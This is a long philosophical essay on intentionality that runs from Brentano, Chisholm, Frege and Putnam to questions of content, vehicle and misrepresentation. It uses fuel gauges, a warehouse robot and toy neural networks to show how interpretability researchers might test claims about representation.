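# The marks of intentionality: aboutness, misrepresentation and the independence of content from its vehicle

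## What it is for a state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief that Paris is crowded in August has this property because it is about Paris. So do a wish for rain, a memory of a wedding, a signpost and the word "piano". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the term comes from the Latin *tendere* and evokes an image of the mind as a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. The modern discussion began in 1874, when Franz Brentano took the idea from medieval authors.

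Aboutness is puzzling because it differs from ordinary physical relations. You can kick a ball only if it exists and is within reach of your foot, but people can think about dinosaurs, which died out long ago, the number seven, which has no location, and Zeus, who never existed. Thoughts can also be wrong about their objects. A kick that misses a ball is not a kick of that ball, but a false belief about Paris is still about Paris.

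Neuroscientists and computer scientists now routinely describe a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network as a representation of an edge, a place or a road sign, but they differ in how much they are claiming. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a loose usage on which any state that reliably correlates with something represents it, so that your heart rate represents your level of excitement. On stricter usages, the state must also be useful to the system, or the system must actually use it.

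### The claim and its parts

Written out in full, the claim has this form:

*State R of system S represents X as being F.*

In a car's fuel gauge, a float rides on the fuel in the tank and works a variable resistor, and the dashboard dial is in effect a voltmeter, as Control Global's *Sometimes a level instrument is only as smart as the guy* describes it. The fuel level sets the height of the float, which sets the resistance, which sets the voltage that moves the needle. Suppose the needle stands at the middle mark. Then the system S is the gauge, R is the needle's position, X is the tank, and F is the property of being half full.

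Philosophers call the needle's position the *vehicle*, the physical state that carries the representation. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, here that the tank is half full. The *object* is the thing the representation is about, if there is such a thing. Here it is the tank, though one could equally pick the fuel or the amount of fuel, and the choice makes no difference yet. The content has a *correctness condition*, which is how things must be for the representation to be right. When the needle is at the middle mark, the representation is right only if the tank is half full.

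Checking whether the condition holds requires a way to measure the fuel without relying on the needle, such as a dipstick or a petrol pump. An article in Control Global describes driving until the car's display showed 8 miles left to empty, then putting 17.9 gallons into a tank rated at 18.5. This tested a representation against its object, and the display's reading was consistent with the amount of fuel added.

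If the float jams halfway up, the needle stays at half while the car burns fuel for another two hundred miles. The needle's content is still that the tank is half full, but the tank is nearly empty. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state has a content that does not fit how things are.

### Four marks, and how the gauge does on them

Philosophers recognise intentional states by a few marks, and four of them matter most for judging a claim of the form above.

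1. An intentional state concerns something beyond itself.
2. Its content can be told apart from the vehicle that carries it.
3. It can be wrong.
4. It can concern something that does not exist.

The gauge plainly has the first mark, aboutness. In *Intentionality*, the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2007) lists the needle of his car's gauge alongside the name "Saul Kripke", a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, and the lines on a street map. He says it is hard to deny that all of them are about something in a shared sense.

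A fuel gauge also shows that content is independent of its vehicle. One car may represent a half-full tank with a needle, and another with four lit bars out of eight. If someone repaints the dial, the same needle at the same angle can represent a quarter-full tank instead, so the content changes while the vehicle stays the same.

The doubts begin with error. Every driver would call the jammed gauge wrong, but it is not obvious that anything in the gauge makes it wrong. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a fuel gauge among other examples, a device's state carries information about a condition only if, as a matter of law, the device would not be in that state unless the condition held. With the float jammed, the needle would stand at the middle whatever the fuel level, so it no longer carries information about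 the fuel. It does not carry false information either, because on this account there is no such thing. To call the gauge wrong, and not just uninformative, one has to add that it is supposed to track the fuel, and the obvious source of that standard is the people who built it and the people who drive with it.

Many philosophers hold that nothing can represent unless it can misrepresent. If they are right, a state that merely covaries with something does not represent it, however close the correlation.

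The gauge does not seem to represent things that do not exist. Suppose someone unbolts it and feeds it a voltage from a battery until the needle rises to the middle. It seems more natural to say that the needle represents nothing, or only the voltage, than that it represents a non-existent tank as half full. But a child's letter to Father Christmas is definitely to him and not to the tooth fairy, even though he does not exist. Speaks makes the same point with the name "Zeus", which is about nothing but purports to be about something, and that is enough for it to count as a case of intentionality.

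### Brentano's passage and its three theses

A short passage in Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which The Logic Museum's *Intentional inexistence* prints in German and English side by side, set the agenda. According to Brentano, all mental phenomena share a distinguishing feature, which medieval Scholastic philosophers had named the "intentional (or mental) inexistence" of an object. He also called this reference to a content, direction toward an object and "immanent objectivity", and conceded that these terms were not free of ambiguity. He warned that "object" here does not mean a thing (in German, *Realität*, something real). Every mental phenomenon includes an object within itself, though each kind does so in its own manner. In a presentation, Brentano's word for simply having something before the mind, something is presented; in a judgment something is affirmed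 or denied, "in love loved, in hate hated, in desire desired". He then wrote, "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it," and concluded that mental phenomena could be defined as those that contain an object in this way.

Brentano wanted psychology to be a science and needed to mark off its subject matter; he was not trying to build a theory of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* points out that the passage supplies one of his six criteria for telling mental phenomena from physical ones. Another was that mental phenomena seem to have no spatial extension. Brentano's purpose partly explains why the passage is hasty, though a great deal of philosophy has since been developed from its few sentences.

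There are three separate claims in them:

- Mental states are directed at things other than themselves.
- The objects of mental states have "intentional inexistence".
- All mental states, and only mental states, are like this.

The claim about direction tends to lead to the claim about inexistence. If loving is a relation, it needs something loved. But a reader may love Anna Karenina, who never lived. So either the reader's love has no object, or its object has some kind of being that real people do not need. "Intentional inexistence" seems to be a name for that kind of being.

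English readers naturally hear "inexistence" as non-existence, and take Brentano to be saying that the mind can direct itself at things that do not exist. On the other reading, the prefix "in" indicates location, and Brentano means that the object exists *in* the mental act.

Tim Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that in 1874 Brentano meant the second and that the problem of Zeus and Pegasus had nothing to do with it. Crane bases this on Brentano's view that science never reaches the real nature of things and studies only phenomena, which are appearances such as light, sound and heat. Brentano held that these are signs of some underlying reality but exist only in the mind. If the objects of thought are all phenomena, then Paris is in the mind just as Pegasus is. Objects that do not exist therefore pose no special difficulty, and Brentano introduced his phrase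 without distinguishing them from objects that do. Such talk has a medieval precedent. In the texts of Thomas Aquinas that The Logic Museum collects, a colour has natural being in the wall and only "intentional being" in the medium that carries it to the eye, rather as wax takes on the shape of a seal without its iron or gold.

Many readers have thought otherwise, and Crane blames the way the book reached them. In 1911 Brentano reissued part of it with an appendix in which he did discuss objects that do not exist, and described thinking of something as at best "quasi-relational". The English translation includes both the original text and the later remarks, so readers can easily read the later worry back into the earlier definition.

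The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars find the in-the-mind reading too strong, because other texts of the same period distinguish the object from a mere correlate of the mental act. Brentano himself protested that he had never meant it, since a man who promises to marry a woman is not promising to marry something that exists only in thought. Yet Crane notes that in the preface of 1911 Brentano said he was "no longer of the opinion" that a mental relation could have anything but a thing as its object, which suggests that his view had changed. Crane seems to have the better case about the wording of 1874.

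The historical question can stay open, since both readings led to useful ideas. If the object of a thought were in the mind, two people could never think about the same city, because each would have a private Paris. Brentano's student Kasimir Twardowski solved this problem by distinguishing a thought's content, which is in the act of thinking, from its object, which generally is not. This is the same distinction as the one between "half full" and the tank. The other reading, about things that do not exist, is the basis for the fourth of the marks above.

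The claim that all and only mental states have intentionality is more disputed. Critics of "all" cite free-floating anxiety and pain, which do not seem to be about anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) answers that two pains may feel exactly alike except that one is in the left hand and the other in the right, which is a difference in what they are directed at, though it grants that the nagging quality of a toothache seems to be something extra. Books, maps and fuel gauges are apparent counterexamples to "only", since they are about things but have no minds. The usual defence is that they get their aboutness from the people who make and read them, whereas minds have theirs without an interpreter.

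Whether a machine state is about something and whether the machine has a mind are separate questions at the start. Speaks insists that it is a mistake to link aboutness and mentality by definition. Someone who claims that a pattern in a network represents a road sign has not yet claimed that the network has a mind. It is fair to worry that the first claim leads to the second, since the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if we found a thing whose aboutness was wholly its own, it would be hard to see what further question remained about whether it had a mind.

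### Two words that look like this one

*Intending* to do something is only one of many mental states that have intentionality. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about the article and about Friday, but the belief that Friday is a holiday is also about Friday. Calling a state of a network "intentional" in the philosopher's sense therefore does not imply that the network did anything on purpose. Speaks observes that translations of Brentano and his student Edmund Husserl add to the confusion, because in them an experience "intends" a tree when it is merely of a tree.

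*Intensionality*, with an s, is a property of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing a term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. When Dolly the cloned sheep was the most famous sheep in the world, John, who had never heard of her, could believe that the world's most famous sheep was famous without believing that Dolly was famous. The two reports of his belief differ only in how they name one animal, yet one is true and the other false. Belief reports often behave like this, so some philosophers have hoped to detect intentionality by looking for intensional reports. But intentionality is a property of the states themselves, not of the sentences that report them.

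### Content and attitude

Believing that the door is shut and wanting it to be shut have the same content but differ in *attitude*, the way the person holds that content. When philosophers ask what makes an internal state the belief that grass is green, they usually split the question, as Speaks does, into what makes the state a belief and what gives it the content that grass is green.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may match word for word. Suppose there is butter on the list but margarine in the basket. If the list is the shopper's, he has made a mistake and should go back for butter. If it is the detective's, the list is wrong and he should correct it. Beliefs are like the detective's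 list and can misrepresent, while desires are like the shopper's and can only go unfulfilled.

Two states of a machine can have the same content but different roles, and this is easy to overlook. A warehouse robot might have two memory registers that both hold the content that crate 12 is on shelf 3. One register records where crates are, and the other records where the robot is to put them. A researcher who can read only the contents cannot tell which register is which. If crate 12 is actually on shelf 5, the researcher cannot tell from either register whether the robot is mistaken or has yet to move the crate.

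Contents also differ in size. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, such as that grass is green or that the tank is half full, but some contents are smaller. The thick blue line on a map of South Bend represents an object, the St. Joseph River, and the word "green" stands for a property. Neither the line nor the word is true or false by itself. The map can be wrong about the river only because the line has a position relative to the map's streets and bridges.

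Reports about brains and networks often specify the property F that a state represents but leave out X, the thing it represents as F. For example, "This unit represents edges" doesn't specify what the unit represents *as* having an edge. It could be this patch of the image, or the surface of an object in front of the camera. These two readings have different correctness conditions, and the second can be false while the first is true. We therefore have to specify X before we can ask whether the unit is ever wrong.

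### The same terms inside a network

A toy network is enough to introduce the remaining vocabulary. A camera points at a glass fuel tank, and its pixel brightness values feed into a hidden layer of three units. Each unit computes a number from these values and passes it to an output unit, which switches on a refill pump when the tank is low. Training has adjusted the network until the pump comes on at the right times, without anyone specifying what each hidden unit should do.

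When the network receives a photograph, its hidden units take the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. These numbers are the network's *activation* for that input. Written as a vector, (0.5, 0.9, 0.5), they specify a point in three-dimensional space. Real networks have thousands of units in a layer, but the idea is the same. The activation takes the needle's place as the natural candidate for the vehicle.

Now show it a thousand photographs of tanks whose level you know. Suppose that the points for full tanks lie towards one end of the space and the points for empty tanks towards the other, spread out along the line (0.6, 0, 0.8). Such a line is a *direction*. To see how far an activation reaches along it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up:

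0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

The second unit contributes nothing to the sum, so it does not affect the position along this line, whatever it responds to (the colour of the wall behind the tank, for example).

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from the network's activations. Here it might compute the sum above and output "more than half full" whenever the result exceeds 0.5. The probe is separate from the network, and its success shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is simple to extract. Baker and colleagues call this a usable format, and point out that a state can carry relevant information this way and still play no part in what the system does.

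An *intervention* tests for that part. The researcher sets the network's internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. Moving the activation half a unit back along the direction changes it to (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), with a score of 0.2. The photograph still shows a tank that is well over half full. If the pump now comes on, the output depends on the position along this direction. Otherwise, the probe may have found a correlation that the network ignores.

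Suppose, finally, that the score is 0.7 but the tank in the photograph is almost empty. The network could be in a state whose content does not fit the tank, as with the jammed float. The probe could also be badly trained, in which case the mistake is the researcher's. The researcher cannot tell which from the score alone, but can get a clue from the pump. If it stays off, as it would for a fuller tank, and comes on once the researcher lowers the score, the network has at least acted on the error.

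## Testing the sentence that reports the state

An easy way to judge whether a state is about something is to examine the sentence that reports it, rather than the state itself. You can check what follows from a sentence, or what happens when you swap one of its words for another, without running an experiment. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), used this approach to turn Brentano's claim about minds into a claim about language. He wanted a "working criterion" that would pick out the kind of sentence we need to describe minds but not to describe anything else.

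### Chisholm's three criteria

Chisholm gave three criteria and called a sentence "intentional" if it met any of them. We use that word for states, so we will say instead that the sentence "passes".

The first criterion concerns existence. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes because neither it nor its denial implies that there are any honest men, or that there are none. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that there is a tub.

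The second test is whether the sentence or its denial implies that a clause inside it is true or false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes because neither it nor its denial implies anything about whether India has tigers. "He is able to visit India" fails because, although it does not imply that he will go, its denial, "He is not able to visit India", implies that he will not.

The third test concerns substitution. In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was the one in command (A), and Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman as president (E). But it was false that most Americans knew that the man who would succeed Truman was the one in command (B), since nobody knew this in 1944. A and E together therefore do not imply B, so A passes. This is intensionality with an s, as in the reports about Dolly the sheep.

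Chisholm needed the third criterion because many reports of knowing and perceiving fail the other two. People can only know what is true and only see what is there.

### Hesperus and Phosphorus

The third criterion goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in 1892 asked how a rational person can hold different beliefs about one and the same object. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, Ava sees Hesperus shining and believes that it is shining. She thinks that "Phosphorus" is the name of some other planet, which she cannot see at the moment. So we have:

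- A: Ava believes that Hesperus is shining. (True)
- E: Hesperus is Phosphorus. (True)
- B: Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining. (False)

By contrast, if Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the man who was prime minister in 2001, whatever Chirac knew about him. If Ava's belief were, like kicking, just a relation between her, a planet and the property of shining, then B would have to be true whenever A was. Ava lacks a piece of astronomical knowledge, which does not make her irrational.

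Frege's solution was to distinguish a name's *reference*, the thing it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses, and Frege held that thoughts are made up of senses. This also explains why Ava would be surprised to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, but not that Hesperus is Hesperus. Frege added that inside a belief report, a name stands for its ordinary sense, not for the planet. On his account, swapping the names changes what the report is about, and so can change whether it is true.

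Ava thinks of Venus under one *aspect*, as the thing she sees in the evening and calls "Hesperus", and not under another. Crane (2008), in *Reply to Nes*, uses John Searle's term "aspectual shape" for this and treats it, along with directedness on an object, as a basic feature of intentional states. So naming a state's object does not fully specify its content. In the formula "R represents X as being F", we need to know both which thing X is and how the system picks it out. Direct-reference theorists, who hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses, have to explain Ava's case in some other way.

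### Chisholm's conclusion and Quine's

Chisholm accepted that some sentences about things without minds pass, and offered "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" as an example. But he claimed that we can replace such a sentence with one that fails: if you press the keys for 7 and 5, the register yields a slip marked 12. He thought that sentences about beliefs had no such replacement, unless we invent special terms for the purpose. For example, instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, we could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but we never need that phrase for anything except minds.

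*Chisholm on Brentano's thesis* separates two theses. The first is that all and only psychological sentences are intentional. The second is that no intentional sentence about psychology is equivalent to a non-intentional sentence. The second thesis is more plausible, and the cash register case does not count against it.

To support this claim, Chisholm examined proposed replacements. Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that the meaning of "Hund" for Karl, who speaks German, is the condition a thing must fulfil for Karl to be willing to apply the word to it. But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says "Hund", the fox fulfils the condition, and Karl's word for dogs is true of a fox. Counting only what holds in most cases does not help. If Karl believes in unicorns, and the one time he thinks he sees one it is a horse, then his word "Einhorn" would be true of that horse. We could require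 that Karl *believe* that the thing fulfils the condition, but then we could no longer use meaning to explain belief.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine agreed with Chisholm, writing in *Word and Object* (1960) that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary" by explaining its terms in other terms. But he drew the opposite conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his dilemma, we can accept that talk of beliefs and meanings is indispensable and deserves its own science, but then we have to give up physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Quine took the other option, which was to keep physicalism and conclude that such talk is baseless and a science of it empty.

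Quine's reason, as *The intentionality of observation* (1973) summarises it, was that all the evidence there could possibly be would not determine whether two people believed the same thing. Asking them would not settle it, because to understand their answers you need a theory of what their words mean, and Quine held that the evidence does not single out one such theory either.

Quine's conclusion depends on the premise he shared with Chisholm. The failure of Carnap's definition does not show that every definition must fail, and many philosophers since have tried to explain aboutness through laws of nature or biological functions. Doing without the idiom also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who deny that there are beliefs and desires have to account for artefacts, which exist because of what their designers believed and wanted. A follower of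 Quine could advise a researcher to describe a network's weights and activations and drop the word "represents". But the researcher could then no longer say that the network had got something wrong, only that its numbers differed from what someone expected.

### Sentences that get the wrong verdict

If Chisholm's criteria picked out the reports of intentional states, then sentences about minds would pass and others would fail. These five show how far that is from true:

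| Sentence | Leaves existence open | Leaves the clause's truth open | Resists substitution | Reports a state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James believes there are tigers in India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| She saw Romain Gary | No | Has no clause | No | Yes |
| It is contingent that Socrates' fourth son was born in Sparta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
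| The pane of glass is liable to break | Yes, as to the breaking | Only in a forced paraphrase | No | No |

The sentence about Romain Gary, a French writer who also published as Émile Ajar, fails every test that applies to it. Anyone who saw Gary saw Ajar, even if she had no idea that they were the same man. Crane's answer is that the experience has an aspect but the report leaves it out. This is better than denying that this kind of seeing is an intentional state. She saw Gary from some angle and in some light, perhaps as a man in a hat, but we can report whom she saw without describing how he looked to her.

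Reports of belief can also leave out the aspect under which the believer thinks of the object. "Caesar believed of Rome that it is situated on the Tiber" implies that Rome exists, and it stays true if "Rome" is replaced with any other name for the city. Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, uses this sentence to show that a report can be about a belief without meeting the first or third criterion.

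The sentence about Socrates' son, also Ciecierski's, has the opposite problem, since it passes all three tests without being about anybody's mind. Something is contingent if it could have been so and could have been otherwise. Socrates had no fourth son, and the sentence does not imply that he had one, or that anybody was born in Sparta. Ciecierski uses another example to show that such sentences resist substitution. It is contingent that the number of planets in the Solar System is eight. But "the number of planets in the Solar System" and "eight" designate the same number, and it is not contingent that eight is eight. Ciecierski concludes that the criteria fail both as necessary conditions and as sufficient ones, whether we take them together or one at a time.

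Chisholm knew that his definitions needed work. His colleague Jaegwon Kim, whom Ciecierski quotes, remembered graduate seminars in the early 1960s at which Chisholm put a new definition on the blackboard each week and invited the class to refute it, which they mostly did. His last attempt was meant to distinguish psychological phrases from those about necessity and possibility. He proposed that a phrase such as "Jones believes that" is psychological if putting it in front of a sentence always produces a contingent one. "Necessarily" fails this test, since "Necessarily, two and two make five" could not have been true. But "Jones knows that" also fails, because nobody could know that two and two make five.

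Substitution can fail even in reports about simple instruments. Suppose that polar bears live at the North Pole, though no law of nature makes them live there. A compass indicates where the North Pole is but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, not where the polar bears live. Substitution fails less often for instruments, however, than for beliefs like Ava's. If it is a law that current flows between two points only when there is a voltage difference between them, then a meter that indicates the current also indicates the voltage difference. But a person who has never heard of the law can believe that a current is flowing without believing anything about voltage. So a unit in a network can carry information about one thing and not another without having an aspect in the sense in which Ava's belief has one.

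### Brittle glass

A pane of glass can be brittle and never break. Brittleness is a *disposition*, a readiness to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and it seems to point towards an event that may never happen. In 1986 C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued that the usual marks of intentionality all fail to distinguish mental states from physical dispositions like this one, and concluded that the marks are too weak.

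Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, accepted much of the argument but found its examples contrived, such as the acid that can turn litmus paper into the only pink object in a certain place. He instead tested each mark on the same two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". Joe may never eat an apple, and the glass may never break, but we have to mention the event each state points to in order to describe it. Both states are also indeterminate. Any apple Joe eats will have a particular size, but he need not want one of any particular size. If the glass breaks, it will break into a definite number of pieces, but it is not liable to break into any particular number.

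Only the substitution test separated the two. Place tried many times to write a version of the glass sentence in which swapping terms changed whether it was true, and he credits the philosopher Mark Sainsbury with convincing him that none of these attempts worked. He concluded that resistance to substitution is a mark of certain sentences, while the other three marks belong to states. On his view, dispositions are intentional, and Brentano was wrong to think that only minds have intentionality.

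The result on substitution may depend on Place's choice of example, since "liable to break" contains no name or description to swap. Anders Nes (2008) gives an example that contains one. A ball may be disposed to attract a metal pretzel even if there are no metal pretzels. There are no passions for shrimp-flavoured ice cream either, so both phrases apply to nothing. But it does not follow that the ball is disposed to attract a passion for shrimp-flavoured ice cream.

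Philosophers disagree about whether physical powers are intentional. George Molnar held that they are, although they represent nothing. Bauer (2022), in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, also counts them as intentional, and treats the linguistic marks as inessential. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, worries that calling powers intentional suggests panpsychism, the view that everything has something like a mind. He thinks a functionalist account can explain dispositions just as well without doing so. Chisholm paraphrased sentences about such powers. He replaced "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" with the statement that if the weapon were suitably placed, Boston would be destroyed, which contains nothing that looks like aboutness.

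Crane replies to Nes that when substitution fails in reports of intentional states, it fails because those reports describe how someone represents the world. It fails in reports of dispositions for some other reason, since fragility does not represent breaking. Causal theories of representation do not make fragility a representation of breaking either, because on those theories effects carry information about their causes, as smoke does about fire, and the breaking of a glass is an effect of its fragility. Crane admits that he should have introduced intentionality as representation from the start and then explained directedness and aspect as features of it.

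This seems right about glass, but it does not provide a test. Voltolini (2020) objects in *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional* that calling a state representational is just another way of saying that it is about something. If "representation" means something more specific, such as a physical vehicle in the brain, Crane has built a particular theory of thought into his definition.

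Voltolini proposes that the difference lies in the objects. When Sean Connery thinks of the Loch Ness monster, he is thinking of a particular thing, though it does not exist, whereas the ball is not disposed to attract any particular metal pretzel, existing or otherwise. This reply requires accepting that some things do not exist, which many philosophers refuse to do. Diogenes is also a problem for it, because he was looking for an honest man but for no honest man in particular. His search resembles the ball's disposition more than it resembles Connery's thought, yet it is plainly a state of mind.

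### Evidence of aspect without a sentence

"The network believes that the tank is half full" and "The brick believes that the tank is half full" both pass the second and third criteria. The word "believes" is enough, because the criteria apply to a sentence whether or not it is true. A report about a network can therefore pass without showing anything about the network. Niel, in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico*, traces the fault to Chisholm's assumption that we should interpret mental concepts through semantic ones. Place adds that the substitution test leaves out animals and infants, who have no language but seem to want things.

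The tests can still make a claim more exact. Suppose a researcher reports that a direction in a network represents Venus. If she would accept the same report with "the second planet from the Sun" in place of "Venus", she has only told us which object the direction is about. If she would not, she has made a claim about aspect, and she needs evidence for it from the network itself.

The warehouse robot can show how we might find such evidence without examining a sentence about the robot. Suppose it keeps one record for crate 12, which it recognises by barcode, and another for the red crate by the door, which it recognises by camera. They are the same crate. The robot scans the barcode, carries the crate to shelf 5 and updates only the first record. Later someone sends it for the red crate, and it drives to the door. It has two internal states for one crate, and they have different effects on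 where it goes. If an engineer now links the records, so that a change to one changes the other, the robot drives to shelf 5.

The experiment needs more care with a language model. The names "Romain Gary" and "Émile Ajar" will produce different activations, but so will two spellings of a single name, because the inputs differ. A difference in aspect should also affect what the model does. One could give the model a new fact about Gary, say that he owned a boat, and see whether it answers accordingly when asked about Ajar. One could then replace the activation that "Gary" produces with the one that "Ajar" produces and see whether the answers change to match. Finally, one could tell the model that Gary and Ajar were the same man, after which facts learned under one name should be available under the other. Invented names would be safer, since the model may already have learned who Ajar was.

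The last step matters most. If two thermometers in one room are each wired to their own heater, their readings are also two states for one temperature, with different effects. But it would be odd to say that the heating system thinks of the temperature under two aspects, because it has no way to register that the two readings concern the same room. Ava, however, can learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and her beliefs then change together.

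The experiment also assumes that both states are about the same thing. If one of the robot's records is about a barcode and the other is about a patch of red, the records are about two objects rather than one object under two aspects.

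## Separating the content from the state that carries it

To show that the warehouse robot had two records of one crate, an engineer has to find the records in its memory and work out what each is about. She can do either without the other. She may discover that the record at a certain memory address determines which shelf the robot drives to, without knowing whether that record is about a crate or a barcode. Or she may be sure that the robot keeps track of crate 12, because it always finds the crate, without knowing where in memory the record is.

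A claim that a state represents something has to name a vehicle and a content, and it can be wrong about either. Suppose a researcher says that one direction in the hidden layer of the refill network represents the fuel level. If she holds the activations at a fixed value along that direction and the pump still comes on at the right times, she has picked the wrong vehicle, or one of several. Suppose instead that the value along that direction falls whenever someone dims the lights, whatever the fuel level. The direction may then represent brightness, in which case she has the right vehicle but the wrong content.

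Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how trained networks work by studying their internal parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping questions about content separate from questions about vehicles. For a language model, a question about content is whether it represents causes and effects in the world or only patterns in how words occur together, and a question about vehicles is whether it uses single units or directions to do so.

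### Why content and vehicle are different things

A content and its vehicle are different things because they have different properties. For example, the word "red" is usually printed in black, and the nerve cells that respond to a ripe tomato are not red.

The mistake is easier to make about time. In an experiment that Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne discuss in *Time and the Observer* (1992), a red spot flashes on a screen, and then a green spot flashes a short distance away. People see a single spot that moves across and turns from red to green about halfway. The brain has no information about the green spot until it flashes, yet the color seems to change before then. Dennett and Kinsbourne answer that, after the green flash, the brain can represent the change as having happened before it, just as a letter written on Friday can describe what happened on Monday. Similarly, an activation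 that a language model computes at the fortieth word of a text can be about the first word.

Different vehicles can also share a content, as the needle and the lit bars did, so the content cannot be identical to either of them. Philosophers sometimes accidentally rule this out by defining representation as an *isomorphism*, which pairs vehicles one to one with the things they represent. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, admits to having used such a definition and now finds it strange because it forbids two vehicles for one thing. Mallory prefers a *homomorphism*, which also preserves the relations between items but lets several vehicles share a content.

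The same state can also carry different contents, as the repainted dial showed. In a computer, the byte 01000001 can stand for the number 65, the letter A in the usual code for text, or a dark grey in an image where 0 is black and 255 is white. The bits alone do not determine which program should decode them. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a string of bits that one program can decode as a picture and another as sound.

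The real vehicle might be the string together with the program that reads it, in which case the picture and the sound have different vehicles. This objection is harder to apply to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Twin Earth is just like our planet, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the two apart. Oscar, who lives on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who is the same inside, down to the last nerve cell. Yet Oscar uses "water" to refer to H₂O, while his double uses it to refer to XYZ. If a spaceship brought Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would be wrong to call it water, though his double would be right to.

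Oscar's body is mostly water, so the two men can't be exact duplicates, but the argument works just as well with a metal that neither body contains. A more serious objection is that "water" in 1750 may have applied to any liquid that looked and behaved like water. If so, both men could correctly apply the word to either liquid, and their words had the same content. Putnam's argument was also about words, and Tyler Burge and others needed further arguments to extend it to thoughts.

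A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on what people meant in 1750. Two identical copies of the refill network, one in a factory in Leeds and one in a factory in Hull, could be in exactly the same internal state. Each copy's state would be about the tank in its own factory. So you couldn't work out which tank a copy's state is about, even from a complete description of the network's insides.

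### Where the vehicle limits the content

Content is less independent of its vehicle in a map than in a sentence. Suppose a list of straight-line distances puts Ashby 10 km from Brook, Brook 10 km from Colne, and Ashby 50 km from Colne. No three places could be arranged like this, so the list must contain an error. A flat map drawn to scale can't contain the same error, because no triangle has sides of 10, 10 and 50 km. Adding a fourth town to the map also fixes its distance from the other three, whereas the list can leave those distances out. The form of a vehicle therefore restricts which contents it can have, including which mistakes.

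Mallory finds both nominal and analogue vehicles in language models. A language model cuts its text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number. Some methods number the tokens arbitrarily, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. Mallory calls such representations nominal. In an analogue system, relations between the vehicles mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map do.

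But a mirrored relation does not automatically represent anything. If a driver uses the map only to check the spelling of town names, he makes no use of the distances between the dots. Mallory reserves the term *structural representation* for cases where the system performs operations on the relations themselves. An attention head, a component of today's language models, does this when it multiplies the activations for different words together to measure how they are related. Mallory argues that older recurrent networks, which compress all their input into one state, have no such operation.

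These limits are compatible with the distinction. The same map can exist on paper and on a screen, as long as the relations between its parts stay the same. The same arrangement of dots could also be a map of somewhere else if the names on it were different. Whether the match between dots and towns also gives the map its content is a separate question.

### Does the content do anything?

If the content can change while the vehicle stays the same, one might suspect that the content has no effects. The pump in the refill network comes on when a score is low. The electronics respond to the number and would respond the same way if it represented the brightness of the wall. The problem is worse with Oscar and his double, who reach for their glasses at the same moment with the same muscles, although one wants H₂O and the other XYZ. Fred Dretske illustrated the problem with a soprano whose high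 notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant.

Jerry Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), replied that the twins also share a *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside them. It yields a thought about H₂O on Earth and a thought about XYZ on Twin Earth. Because narrow content is internal, it could cause bodily movements. But it is not about anything until an environment is specified, which makes it doubtful that it is content at all. Fodor later abandoned the idea.

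Dretske replied in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing what triggers a behaviour from what shaped the system so that this trigger would produce it. The low score turns the pump on now. But the score is connected to the pump because it varied with the fuel level during training, and training strengthened connections that turned the pump on at the right times. So what the score indicated during training helps explain its effects now. Critics object that this gives content a role only in the past, since a network with the same weights but no such history would run the pump just as well.

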